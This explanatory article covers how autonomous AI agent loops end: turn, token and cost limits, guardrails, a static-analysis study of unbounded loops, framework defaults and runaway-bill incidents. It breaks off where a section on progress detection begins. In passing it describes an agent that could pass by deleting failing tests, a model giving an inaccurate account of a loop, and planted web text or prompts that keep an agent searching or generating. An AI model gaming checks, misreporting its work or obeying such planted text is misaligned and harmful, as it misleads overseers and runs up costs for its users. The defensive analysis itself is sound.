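# Stop conditions for autonomous AI agents: runaway loops, excessive guardrails and budget caps

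## How an agent loop runs and the ways it can end

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, picks an action and ordinary software carries it out. The software returns the result to the model, which then picks another action. This repeating cycle is called the agent loop. People use agents for tasks that take an unpredictable number of steps, such as repairing code, settling a customer's complaint or searching many sources for an answer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the path as it goes, from workflows, in which programmers set the path in advance.

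Nobody fixes the number of steps in an agent loop, so the loop needs a stop condition, which is any rule or event that ends it. Without a working stop condition, an agent can repeat itself for hours, and each repetition costs money. But an agent under too many restrictions may do nothing useful.

### A failing test in four turns

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a manual page for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, follows one small job from start to finish. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of program code. The tests are in a second file, auth.test.ts, and they run the code and report whether it behaves as it should.

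The agent software begins by sending the model a prompt, which contains the request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. Sending a prompt and receiving a response is a model call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens during a call in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software converts them back into text. The cost of a call depends on how many tokens it uses.

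Each turn is one pass through the loop. In the first turn the model returns a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, in this case run the tests. The software runs them, three fail, and the output goes back to the model. In the second turn the model calls a tool to read both files. In the third it makes two tool calls, one to edit auth.ts and one to rerun the tests, and the three failing tests now pass. In the fourth it returns a sentence reporting the fix and no tool call, so the software has nothing to execute and the loop ends.

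A run is everything the agent does on one task. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's turn limit counts single passes through the loop, and that is the meaning that matters for stopping a run.

The text the model receives at each call, its context, grows during the run. By the fourth call it holds the instructions, the first test output, both files, the edit and the second test output. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, and when a long run approaches that limit, the software replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. An instruction such as "give up after five attempts" in the opening prompt could therefore disappear. Anthropic advises developers to keep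 lasting rules in a file that the software sends again with every request.

On a larger project, the model might have used its second turn to start a sub-agent to search the code for everything that depends on auth.ts. A sub-agent is another agent with its own loop and a fresh context, and it returns only its final answer, as the result of a tool call. It may have taken two turns or two hundred to produce that answer, and all of that work is still part of the run.

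### Six endings

The run above ended because the model stopped asking for tools. There are five other ways it could have ended.

| What ends the run | In the failing-test task | Does it count as success? |
|---|---|---|
| The model returns a reply with no tool call | The model reports that it has fixed the bug | Only if the report is true |
| A check outside the model passes | Separate code runs the tests and finds no failures | Yes, as far as the tests reach |
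| The run reaches a limit | The agent has used up its turns, time, tokens or money | No, even if the file is already repaired |
| A no-progress detector fires | Several edits in a row leave the same three tests failing | No |
| An unrecoverable error occurs | The connection to the model breaks down | No |
| A human stops it | The developer cancels the run | No |

The model's reply and the outside check are exits, which are stop conditions that depend on what happens during the run. A limit is a fixed maximum that code enforces regardless of the model's output.

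Anthropic's software labels a run "success" when the model finishes normally. The label records how the loop ended, not whether the code works. Bolin points out that the final message may be just a question to the user. In the example, the test output from the third turn is better evidence than the model's closing sentence. *Building effective agents* calls such evidence "ground truth" from the environment, and Anthropic considers it crucial that an agent get some at every step, but the loop doesn't force it to. If the model had edited the file without rerunning the tests, the run could have ended with the same sentence and the same label.

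An outside check closes part of that gap. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command with which the user defines what "done" means. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model compares the work with that definition and sends the agent back until it meets the goal or has used a set number of turns. Anthropic recommends objective criteria, such as a number of tests passed, but the check then depends on the quality of the tests. An agent with permission to edit auth.test.ts could pass by deleting the failing tests. Even unaltered tests cover only what somebody thought to test, which is why *Building effective agents* still recommends that a human review whether a solution fits the wider system.

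Limits have the opposite defect because they take no account of the work. Anthropic's toolkit sets no maximum on turns or spending unless the developer chooses one, and a run that reaches a chosen maximum ends with an error label and no final text. A limit of two turns would have stopped the example before the edit. Anthropic tells developers to allow one turn for the closing reply, so a limit of three would end the run with an error even though the file was repaired and all tests passed. Neither a "success" nor an "error" label reliably shows whether the file works, so anyone who needs to know has to run the tests.

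Most failures inside a run do not end it. The three in the first turn gave the model useful information to work from. An error ends the run when it breaks the loop itself, as when the model provider's service fails or the program crashes. A no-progress detector handles cases between these two by ending or redirecting a run when recent turns have changed nothing that matters, though it is difficult to tell a stuck agent from a slow one.

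A person can cancel a run. Software can also escalate by handing the unfinished task to a person. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends escalation once an agent has exceeded a set number of retries or actions. The task has not succeeded, but a developer who receives the test output and a record of two failed repairs can use them to continue the work.

### Guardrails and limits

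A guardrail is a rule or check that can block, alter or delay an agent's action. OpenAI's guide lists several types, including a classifier that flags off-topic requests, a filter for personal information in replies, and blocklists of terms. It also suggests that developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can write data or only read it, whether its effects can be reversed, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then trigger a further check or a request for a human to step in.

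A guardrail applies to a single action and a limit applies to the whole run, so they protect against different things. If the agent's first tool call would delete the project folder, a limit of thirty turns won't prevent it. If the agent runs the same harmless test command four hundred times, a guardrail that examines each command by itself will allow every one, so stopping the loop requires a limit that counts turns or calls.

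Guardrails and limits usually also differ in their effect. When a guardrail denies a tool call in Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The run continues, whereas a limit would end it. The difference is less clear in OpenAI's toolkit, where guardrails run alongside the agent and raise an exception when they find a violation, which can also end the run. They are still guardrails, because a single message or action triggers them. OpenAI's advice on human intervention makes the same distinction between two triggers, an accumulation of failures and a single sensitive step such as authorizing a large refund.

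### Too little control and too much

Suppose the tests in auth.test.ts fail for a reason that no edit to auth.ts can fix, such as needing a database that nobody has started. The model edits the file, runs the tests, gets three failures and edits again. Each turn looks reasonable on its own. But the tests never pass, the model never returns a reply without a tool call, and the developer has set no limit, so the agent is still retrying in the morning.

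Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that no working limit covered, and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. Because the search covered only code, the count gives little indication of how often these loops actually run away.

A developer who has heard such stories might instead restrict the agent to pre-approved tools and approve only reading and searching. The agent can then find the bug in auth.ts but can't edit the file. This kind of failure is inaction, in which an agent capable of doing its task properly is prevented from doing it or declines to. A guardrail makes a false block when it stops an action it should have allowed. The run is short and cheap, and it ends by itself with a message that the agent could not make the change. Because that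 message contains no tool call, the run is presumably recorded as a success, and a developer who watches only for errors and high bills will miss the failure.

A single set of defaults can have both problems. By default, Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on turns or spending. In its "default" permission mode, a tool call that needs approval and hasn't received it goes to an approval function that the developer must supply. If there is no such function, the call is denied. A developer who configures nothing therefore gets an agent that can run indefinitely but can't edit files.

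Fixing one failure can easily cause the other. A developer who finds the agent still running in the morning might forbid it to edit files, but that doesn't necessarily stop the loop. The model receives each denial as another result and usually responds by trying another approach, such as a shell command that rewrites the file, then a script that does the same. If the guardrails block those too, the agent spends its turns on denied actions, and the run continues without accomplishing anything. Hou and colleagues found a related loop in a project called LiteRAG, whose code asks a model for a plan, rejects any plan that fails a check, and asks again. Checking plans is sensible, but the code doesn't cap the number of attempts, so repeated rejections keep the loop going.

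The developer could instead set a very tight limit, such as two turns. The agent in the example would then always diagnose the problem but stop before repairing it, which would look to the user much like inaction.

Requiring a person to approve each action lets them review it, and it also stops the agent when nobody is there to answer. A developer who removes the approval prompts because they are slow therefore loses both the review and a stop condition.

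AutoGPT was an early public example. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards released the open-source program on 30 March 2023. It split a user's goal into smaller tasks and worked through them with OpenAI's models. In its "continuous mode", it ran without asking for the user's authorization. AutoGPT's documentation advises against this mode, warning that it "may cause your AI to run forever". The documentation gives Ctrl+C as the way to exit, but also lists an optional setting for the number of times to run. TechTarget's *What is AutoGPT?* adds that the mode could run up significant costs. Limits on turns or iterations have since become common in agent frameworks, the toolkits developers now use to build most such programs. Developers can still do without these limits. For example, the AI SDK, one such toolkit, has a ready-made stop condition that never triggers and leaves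 the agent to finish by itself.

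## Exits that the model controls and limits that it does not

If an agent loop's exit depends on what the model returns, the loop may stop as intended nearly every time, but it has no upper limit on how long it can run. Hou and colleagues' main example is a short piece of code from bisheng, an open-source project on GitHub.

### A web search with no last turn

The bisheng code sends requests to models from Moonshot, a model provider. Each response carries a label, finish_reason, which records why the model stopped producing text. The value "tool_calls" means that the model has requested a tool. The code then works as follows:

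1. It sends the message history to the model.
2. If the response requests a web search, it adds the response and a tool message to the history.
3. If finish_reason is "tool_calls", it returns to the first step. Otherwise it hands back the response and ends.

On an ordinary question, the model might search once or twice and then write an answer, which changes the label and ends the loop. Nothing else in the code can end it, because there is no timeout and no maximum number of tool calls or passes. Each search also lengthens the history.

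The code contains a "break" statement that runs when the model requests any tool other than web search. It exits only the inner loop, which goes through the requested tools one by one. The label is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop calls the model again.

The finish_reason test is therefore an exit, not a limit, and the difference matters most when someone wants the loop to continue. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the code but can write a document, web page or support ticket that the agent will read. Such an attacker might keep a model searching just by writing on every page that the real answer is on the next one.

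The loop is also easy to overlook because it sits inside a wrapper, a piece of code that other programs call as if it were the model. A program makes one call and waits for the reply. If an agent built on this wrapper had a limit of ten turns, the whole series of searches would fall within a single turn, so the limit would never stop the loop.

### A cap on the inner agent

A limit works only if it covers the whole path that repeats. In the bisheng case, an outer turn limit would not stop a loop inside one turn. Hou and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a limit on an inner agent does not stop a loop outside it.

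Suppose one agent writes a summary and a second model, the evaluator, judges it. The developer limits the writer to ten turns per run. When the evaluator rejects a summary, the code restarts the writer with the evaluator's comments and resets its turn counter to zero. After fifty rejections, the writer may have taken 500 turns without exceeding its limit in any run, and the loop can continue because the code doesn't limit the number of evaluations.

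A reviewer who searched this code for a turn limit would find one and might stop looking. The code still needs a limit on the number of evaluations, or a single counter that includes both the writer's turns and the calls to the evaluator. A limit of five evaluations would restrict the writer to fifty turns in total.

### Searching 6,549 projects for missing limits

Hou and colleagues wrote IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loops") to find such loops by reading source code without executing it. Searching for loop statements isn't enough, because many agent loops contain none. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it, or connect a late step of a workflow to an earlier one.

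The program first records the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in each project, and translates the conventions of eight agent frameworks into a common vocabulary. It joins these records into a graph that shows which steps can follow which, and looks for cycles, which are groups of steps that lead back to themselves. It leaves exits and limits out of the graph at this stage because they may stop a repetition but don't cause one. The program then discards cycles that the agent can't reach and familiar harmless ones, such as code that pages through a list of results. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what controls whether the cycle repeats, and checks whether a limit constrains that decision or the whole path.

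The projects were Python applications with at least one GitHub star and 33.4 million lines of code in total. IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5, a language model, filtered out candidates whose code showed a firm limit or no real agent loop, which left 74. Two authors read these independently and confirmed 68 as failures. The other six loops did have limits, but in places that IAL-Scan couldn't connect to the loop, such as a step counter outside the loop body.

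Retries without a limit make up a quarter of the 68 failures. The next most common patterns are tool-call loops like the one in bisheng, with 16 cases (23.5%), and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns, with 14 (20.6%). The other 21 failures include workflow cycles, messages that re-enter the agent, and evaluators that call an agent repeatedly. Hou and colleagues list a missing exit as a cause in only 23 of the 68, so the other 45 presumably had an exit but no limit.

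One of the confirmed cases is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for developers. The code calls the model inside a "while True" loop that ends when the model responds with text or a tool call. If the response is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. This is a reasonable fix for an occasional empty response, but if the model returns nothing every time, the loop repeats indefinitely and the history keeps growing.

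The 47 projects with confirmed failures are about 0.7% of the sample, but the other 99.3% are not necessarily safe. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues gave the same task to OpenAI's Codex and to a language model that read files one at a time. These tools raised 239 alerts at places IAL-Scan had not reported, and Hou's team confirmed seven as real failures. But they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate. The remaining 6,285 projects had no second search, so nobody knows what share of the unbounded loops IAL-Scan found.

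The count also depends on the filtering model. In three runs of the analysis, the program produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the final lists contained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The published figure of 68 comes from the first run. Codex found 50 of those 68 failures and the file-by-file model found 23, but this comparison favors IAL-Scan because the 68 are by definition failures that IAL-Scan reported, so it could not have missed any.

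The study also deliberately leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, such as a model that keeps rewording the same failed search. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum for one kind of defect, a missing limit visible in the source code. It does not measure how often a working limit stops a run that was making no progress.

### Default limits in agent frameworks

All 68 failures occurred in projects built on frameworks that offer some way to limit a loop. The frameworks differ in what they count and in what they return to the developer when the limit is reached.

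| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Super-steps, or rounds of the scheduler | 25 | The run raises an error |
| LangChain, optional call limits | Model calls or tool calls | None until the developer adds one | The run can end normally and keep its results |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model calls, each including its tool calls | 10, according to Tessl | The run raises an error or returns a reply prepared by the developer |

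LangGraph, made by LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. In each round, called a super-step, the scheduler runs every node that is due, so nodes running in parallel count as one super-step. The default limit is 25 super-steps, according to LangChain's JavaScript documentation and its Python reference page, *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*. An environment variable can change the default for a whole installation, according to a reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*.

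A super-step is different from a turn. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi was puzzled that a run with a limit of 50 had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls and finished without an error. Another user, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code that each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, even if the round contains several calls. The run had used about 33 to 35 super-steps.

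Some code added to the agent also uses up super-steps. LangChain lets developers insert their own code before or after each model call, and each insertion becomes a separate node. By pawel-twardziak's formula, the default limit of 25 allows twelve model calls in a plain agent, but only six with one insertion before each call and one after. A developer who adds logging in both places could therefore halve the number of turns without changing the limit.

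In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the count is closer to what a developer would expect. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model invocation together with any tool calls that follow from it. That page gives the default maximum only as the name of a constant. Third-party documentation by Tessl gives it as 10, so a developer who relies on that figure should check the installed version. When one agent hands a task to another during a run, the loop continues under the same maximum. But the maximum applies to each call of the runner separately, so a developer who built the writer and evaluator above by calling the runner repeatedly would give the writer a new allowance each time.

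Hou and colleagues also describe the controls in three other tools. CrewAI caps iterations with max_iter, and LangChain's AgentExecutor does so with max_iterations. According to LangChain's documentation, turning that cap off may cause an infinite loop. AutoGen, which runs conversations between agents, accepts both a maximum number of turns and a test that recognizes a closing message. The maximum is a limit, but the test is an exit because it depends on an agent writing that message. AutoGen projects accounted for 22 of the 68 failures, second only to LangGraph's 23. These counts don't show that the two frameworks are riskier, since a popular framework will appear more often in any sample.

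A loop inside a single node can get around LangGraph's limit. This may explain why LangGraph tops the list even though its limit is on by default and IAL-Scan treats a framework's default limit as sufficient. The function in NVIDIA's assistant has the form of a LangGraph node. If it runs as one, the scheduler counts one super-step for the whole run, however many times the function calls the model.

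Even where a limit covers the loop, the value set in the code may not be the one that applies. The forum thread *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error "Recursion limit of 25 reached"* describes an agent that stopped at 25 although its developer had configured 100. Another user suspected that a different part of the program had overwritten the setting when it started the agent. The developer found out because the limit was lower than intended and caused an error. An unintentionally higher limit would produce no error until a run had gone on too long.

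When a run reaches the limit, the developer can't tell from the error alone what went wrong. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* illustrates the usual cause with a graph in which nodes A and B lead only to each other. It adds that a complex graph may reach the default limit in normal operation, and suggests raising the limit in that case, to 1,000 in its example. Raising the limit is the right response for the complex graph, but it would only make the two-node cycle repeat for another 975 super-steps.

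When a run ends in an error, the developer can also lose the work already done. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's toolkit reported that neither the final output nor the last tool result was available after the error. In LangGraph, a program can keep partial results by reading the agent's state after each super-step or by saving it in checkpoints. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handler that returns a prepared reply in place of the error, such as a sentence asking the user to narrow the request. This is better for the user, but the program then receives what looks like a normal final answer. Unless the developer records the event separately, a run that hit its limit will be hard to tell from one that finished.

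### Why a finite budget ends a loop

A limit works regardless of how the model behaves. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this for an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent has one budget for tool calls and another for the tokens that the model produces. The proof adds the two remaining amounts into a single number, which is convenient to track but does not measure cost.

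The proof assumes that every turn after which the loop continues reduces at least one of the two budgets by at least a fixed amount, ζ, and that neither budget ever increases. Let B be the sum of the two budgets at the start. After n turns, at most B − nζ remains. The remainder can't be negative, so n can't exceed B/ζ. The loop therefore ends within ⌈B/ζ⌉ turns, which is B/ζ rounded up to a whole number.

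A token budget would have stopped the agent that was trying to repair auth.ts while its tests waited for a database that nobody had started. If the budget is 100,000 tokens and every turn uses at least 2,000, the agent can take at most 100,000 / 2,000 = 50 turns. With 101,000 tokens, the limit rounds up to 51, because the 1,000 left after fifty turns would cover part of another. A typical turn uses more than the minimum, so the run would normally end sooner. The tests would still fail, but the agent would not still be editing the same file the next morning.

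For a token budget to guarantee that a loop ends, each turn must use at least a fixed minimum number of tokens. If each turn used half of what remained of a 100,000-token budget, the agent would spend 50,000 tokens, then 25,000, then 12,500, and would never use up the budget. Tokens come in whole numbers, so a turn that uses any tokens uses at least one. That minimum only guarantees that the loop ends within 100,000 turns, which is too high a limit to control costs.

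A limit can't stop a loop made up of actions it doesn't count. Suppose the developer's only limit is twenty tool calls. If the model starts returning empty responses and the code handles them as NVIDIA's assistant does, each pass makes a model call but no tool call, so the number of remaining tool calls never falls. A budget for output tokens might miss this loop too, because a provider could record an empty response as zero tokens. A limit on model calls would stop the loop if it counted every call, including those that fail or return nothing.

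Retries break the second premise when they reset the counter. If the auth.ts agent reaches its fifty turns and raises an error, the surrounding code may start it again with a new allowance of 100,000 tokens. With three retries, the agent can take 200 turns. If the code retries after every error, the total has no bound, even though each attempt stops at its limit. The evaluator's repeated calls to the writer had the same effect. A program that resumes a LangGraph run from a checkpoint with a higher limit also adds to the budget. This does little harm when a person does it once, but code that does it automatically removes the limit.

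Sub-agents raise a similar problem. If each one receives its own 100,000 tokens, the total depends on how many the model decides to start. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget and pass it along the whole path, so that retries and sub-agents draw on what remains.

The proof limits the number of turns but not how long each one takes. If a tool waits forever for a database to respond, the agent stays in the same turn, uses no more tokens and never reaches its limit. For this reason, OpenAI's toolkit lets developers set a timeout on an individual tool. A time limit on the whole run would cover any tools without a timeout.

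## How a loop becomes a large bill

The budget in Fang and colleagues' proof counts only the tokens the model produces, but providers also charge for the tokens it receives. During a long run, these input tokens can make up most of the bill because the software resends the whole history with every call.

### The cost of resending the history

Suppose each turn of the auth.ts agent adds t tokens to the history, counting the model's reply, its edit and the test output. The first call sends t tokens, the second 2t and the third 3t. Over n turns the agent sends

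t + 2t + 3t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2

input tokens. With t = 2,000, fifty turns send 2.55 million tokens and 500 turns send 250.5 million. At $4 per million input tokens, the fifty turns cost about $10 and the 500 turns cost about $1,002. Ten times as many turns cost almost a hundred times as much, because the total grows roughly with the square of n. The first call costs less than a cent. The 500th sends a million tokens and costs $4, all for one more attempt at the same three tests.

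The formula leaves out two smaller costs. The agent resends its standing instructions and tool descriptions with every call, so 10,000 tokens of these would add five million tokens, or $20, over 500 turns. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but the model produces each one only once, so their total cost rises in proportion to the number of turns.

Caching and compression both reduce the cost. With caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with the same tokens. This suits agents because each call normally repeats the previous one and adds to the end. Compression replaces older turns with a summary. The table compares the two methods for the example above, assuming that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that whenever the history reaches 100,000 tokens, compression replaces it with a 10,000-token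 summary. The compression column includes the cost of reading the history to write each summary.

| Turns | Whole history at full price | With caching | With compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10.20 | $1.38 | $10.20 |
| 100 | $40.40 | $4.76 | $21.40 |
| 500 | $1,002 | $104 | $115 |
| 1,000 | $4,004 | $408 | $231 |

Caching makes each token cheaper, but the total cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, so going from 500 turns to 1,000 roughly quadruples it. Compression caps each call at 100,000 tokens, so each turn costs at most about $0.40 and doubling the number of turns only about doubles the total. Developers can combine the two, but each new summary changes the early part of the prompt, and the provider then has to process it again.

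Compression can also prolong a bad run. Without it, the history in the example would fill a 200,000-token context window after a hundred turns, and the next call would fail, ending the run with an error after it had cost about $40. Compression removes this accidental limit, so the agent can keep trying to fix the tests until something else stops it.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, gives an example in which costs rise faster. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, OWASP puts the cost of a turn at roughly $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. This is a 500-fold increase, compared with 100-fold under the formula, so the later turns presumably add more text than the first. If the cost rises linearly, the session costs about $25. OWASP is concerned that many such sessions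 together cost hundreds of dollars, yet no single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, which restricts how much a user can send in a given period.

### An accounting agent, a journalist and a chief executive

A bill can also grow quickly because each call is expensive from the start. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (September 2026) describes a case study from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. An accounting agent entered a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the incident disrupted ongoing business transactions.

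These figures work out to about $3.30 per call and more than four calls a second. At the $4 price used above, $3.30 would pay for more than 800,000 input tokens. One model working through a single history is unlikely to process prompts of that size four times a second. The agent was probably making many calls at once, or calling services that cost more than a language model, but Help Net Security doesn't specify which.

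The article doesn't say what started the loop either. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives a cause and attributes it to the Mandiant report. In his account, a global financial-services provider had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data. A formatting tool failed on that record, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct it. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, which would explain the disrupted transactions. These details are second-hand, and Alfred Churchill, who runs Workloft, a small company that operates its own agents, uses them to argue for the kind of controls Workloft has adopted. The sequence is plausible, though, since retrying without a limit was the most common pattern Hou and colleagues found in source code.

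Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, lost much less money over a much longer period. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) recounts how a software glitch erased his chats in Codex. He reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project, and the agent began reviewing the same data over and over. He wasn't checking it because it was running on a computer at home while he spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection. OpenAI charged him $5 each time his credit ran out, on some days more than 20 times. He had never set a limit on these automatic top-ups, which had cost him just under $500 by the time he noticed.

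That comes to nearly a hundred separate charges, each too small to attract much attention, and OpenAI gave Albergotti no refund. When he asked Codex what had happened, it replied that the agent had taken his prompt "too literally", although Codex had written the prompt itself. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of the cause, but the repeated reviewing and the charges are better supported because Albergotti reports them from his own experience.

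Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was at dinner when he checked his usage dashboard on his phone and saw what his weekend coding session had cost, Lichtenberg reported in Fortune (*This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, 2026). He had been using Claude to write and debug code remotely, and his account automatically bought more credit in steps of $1,000, according to a retelling in the newspaper Mint. Many of his staff have to ask for approval when they reach a spending limit, but Jenkins has no such limit.

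The headline figure of $1,000 equals one top-up, so it may not match the value of the tokens Jenkins had used by then. The accounts also don't describe a loop. Jenkins told Fortune that agents often waste money through their own mistakes, but he also blamed users who encourage an agent to keep exploring an idea beyond the original task. Some of the weekend's work may have been useful. His case shows that an agent can run up a large bill without repeating itself, so a check for repeated actions might not have stopped it.

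In both cases, automatic top-ups removed a stop condition. An account with a fixed amount of credit would have rejected further calls once the credit ran out.

### The $47,000 story

A more dramatic story has circulated widely among developers, but the evidence for it is much weaker. As PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* summarizes it, four agents were doing market research in November 2025. An agent called the Analyzer produced content, and one called the Verifier asked for further analysis. The Analyzer complied, the Verifier asked again, and the exchange went on for 11 days at a cost of $47,000.

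The mechanism is credible and matches the earlier example of a writer and an evaluator with no limit on rejections. But PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls on agents' tool calls, traced the story to several blog posts that appear to share one original author, so they don't confirm one another. It found no named victim or conventional incident report, and it marks the case as only partly verified. It still says the dollar figure appears genuine, but doesn't explain why.

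The numbers are also hard to reconcile. In PolicyLayer's summary, weekly spending went from $127 to $891, then $6,240 and $18,400, before somebody shut the system down at $47,000. Those four weeks are already longer than the reported 11 days. The four amounts total $25,658, so if $47,000 is the full bill, another $21,342 must have been spent after the fourth week, which makes the run even longer. The loop could have started late, after weeks of ordinary use, but then part of the $47,000 paid for that use and the loop cost less than reported. Alternatively, the final 11 days alone might have cost $47,000, but then weekly spending had already risen 145-fold before the loop began, and PolicyLayer doesn't explain why.

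A growing history alone would not explain such a steep rise. If an agent works at a steady pace and resends its whole history with each call, its total cost grows with the square of the time, so the weekly costs rise in a ratio of about 1:3:5:7. The fourth week would cost about seven times as much as the first, not 145 times. Either something else also increased, such as the number of tasks running at once, or the figures are wrong.

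The $47,000 figure has spread beyond the blog posts. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the data-security vendor Cyera, write in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that budgets and call-rate caps can turn a $47,000 incident into a $200 one, but they cite no source for either amount. Readers who see the figure in both places could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Until someone identifies the company or produces an invoice, the story is best treated as an illustration of how two agents could keep each other running.

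### Loops, heavy use and attacks

An agent can run up a large bill because it is stuck or because the work its owner wants costs more than expected, so the bill alone doesn't show that the agent was stuck. Albergotti's agent was stuck. It kept reviewing data that it had already reviewed, and stopping it earlier would have saved him money without losing him anything.

Suppose a team budgets $1,000 for a hundred code repairs at $10 each and receives a bill for about $2,000. The agent may have made two hundred repairs. It may have made the planned hundred at $20 each because the code was harder to fix than the team had assumed. Or it may have made the hundred at $10 each and then spent $1,002 on one more run that took 500 turns and repaired nothing. Only the last case is a loop without progress. To find out which one happened, the team needs the cost and result of each run.

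Uber's experience looks more like heavy use than a loop. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had spent its entire 2026 token budget in the first four months, partly because of high usage of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate it would spend three times its budget by the end of the year. Uber may simply have set the budget too low for work that it valued. Much of the use may also have been wasteful, since the article describes a wider fashion for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Employees at Meta had set up an informal leaderboard, which the company took down. According to the same article, Salesforce expected to pay Anthropic about $300 million for the year, far more than any of the runaway bills above. The article doesn't attribute that bill to a loop.

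Outsiders can also run up a bill deliberately. OWASP includes this risk under "unbounded consumption", which rose from tenth place in its 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models to sixth in the 2026 list. SC Media describes the category as an application's lack of proper controls over how it consumes resources. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so it covers Albergotti's loop as well as sabotage. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high*, the security company Forcepoint warns that a badly configured automation or a long session can cause runaway costs by accident.

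Forcepoint simulated an attack in which an agent's information source keeps generating new work. SC Media reports that a research agent received a list of further "related topics" with every result and tried to investigate them all. Without a limit on calls or depth, it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent, which had both limits and a circuit breaker that stops the run when tasks multiply too quickly, made one call for $0.02.

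Forcepoint chose both the 500-call cutoff and the price of $0.02 per call, so the resulting $10 is not an estimate of what a real attack would cost. The company used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and it has not yet seen this attack in practice. The growth in lookups is still a concern. If each result suggests three new topics and the agent follows every one, the first six rounds require 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 lookups, and the seventh requires another 729.

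Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who described the simulation, also warns of an attack that needs no loop. The attacker adds a sentence to an ordinary question, telling the model to question its own reasoning from every possible angle. The model then produces a large number of tokens before it answers. This happens within one call, so a turn limit would not prevent it.

Attackers with stolen credentials can run up a large bill without influencing the victim's agent. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes what researchers at Google and Mandiant call LLMjacking, in which criminals break into a company's cloud accounts and run AI models at its expense. Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, got stolen access from one thief, who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim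 with nearly a million dollars in token costs. Another group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's security alerts.

The Jet Night bill works out to more than 60,000 calls an hour at just under $2 each. The company's own agents may have been working normally throughout, although the invoice might look much like the one for the accounting agent's 15,000 calls at $3.30 each. A limit in the agents' code would not have helped, because the thief called the models directly. The company would have needed a limit on the account or the key, and somebody to revoke the stolen access.

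### How often agents overspend

Surveys and incident counts tend to group these causes together. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) surveyed people who manage technology spending at companies in the United States, Britain and India, and found that 97% of the organizations had seen at least one agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. The figure is a share of organizations, so a company with one small overrun in ten thousand sessions counts the same as one with an overrun every day.

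In a Cognizant survey, 36% of organizations reported a runaway session that materially affected their budget or operations. Only 32% had an automatic breaker for loops and retries, the least common safeguard in the survey. The results are self-reported, and Cognizant is a consultancy with a commercial interest in the problem. Cognizant acknowledges that the results don't prove runaway sessions caused the budget overruns that 72% of organizations reported.

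From 7,246 public reports, Halamish and Tokarev identified 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's production systems without an attacker. Their text lists 19 cases of financial harm, but their chart shows ten, and they don't explain the difference. Neither figure is a count of runaway loops, because the category also includes trading agents that lost money. They add that their sources overrepresent incidents dramatic enough for someone to report. Albergotti described his $500 loss to a loop in his technology column, which most people with similar losses couldn't do.

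## Telling a stuck agent from a slow one

A no-progress detector, unlike a limit, is supposed to end only stuck runs, so it needs a sign of progress that software can check.

### Activity and progress

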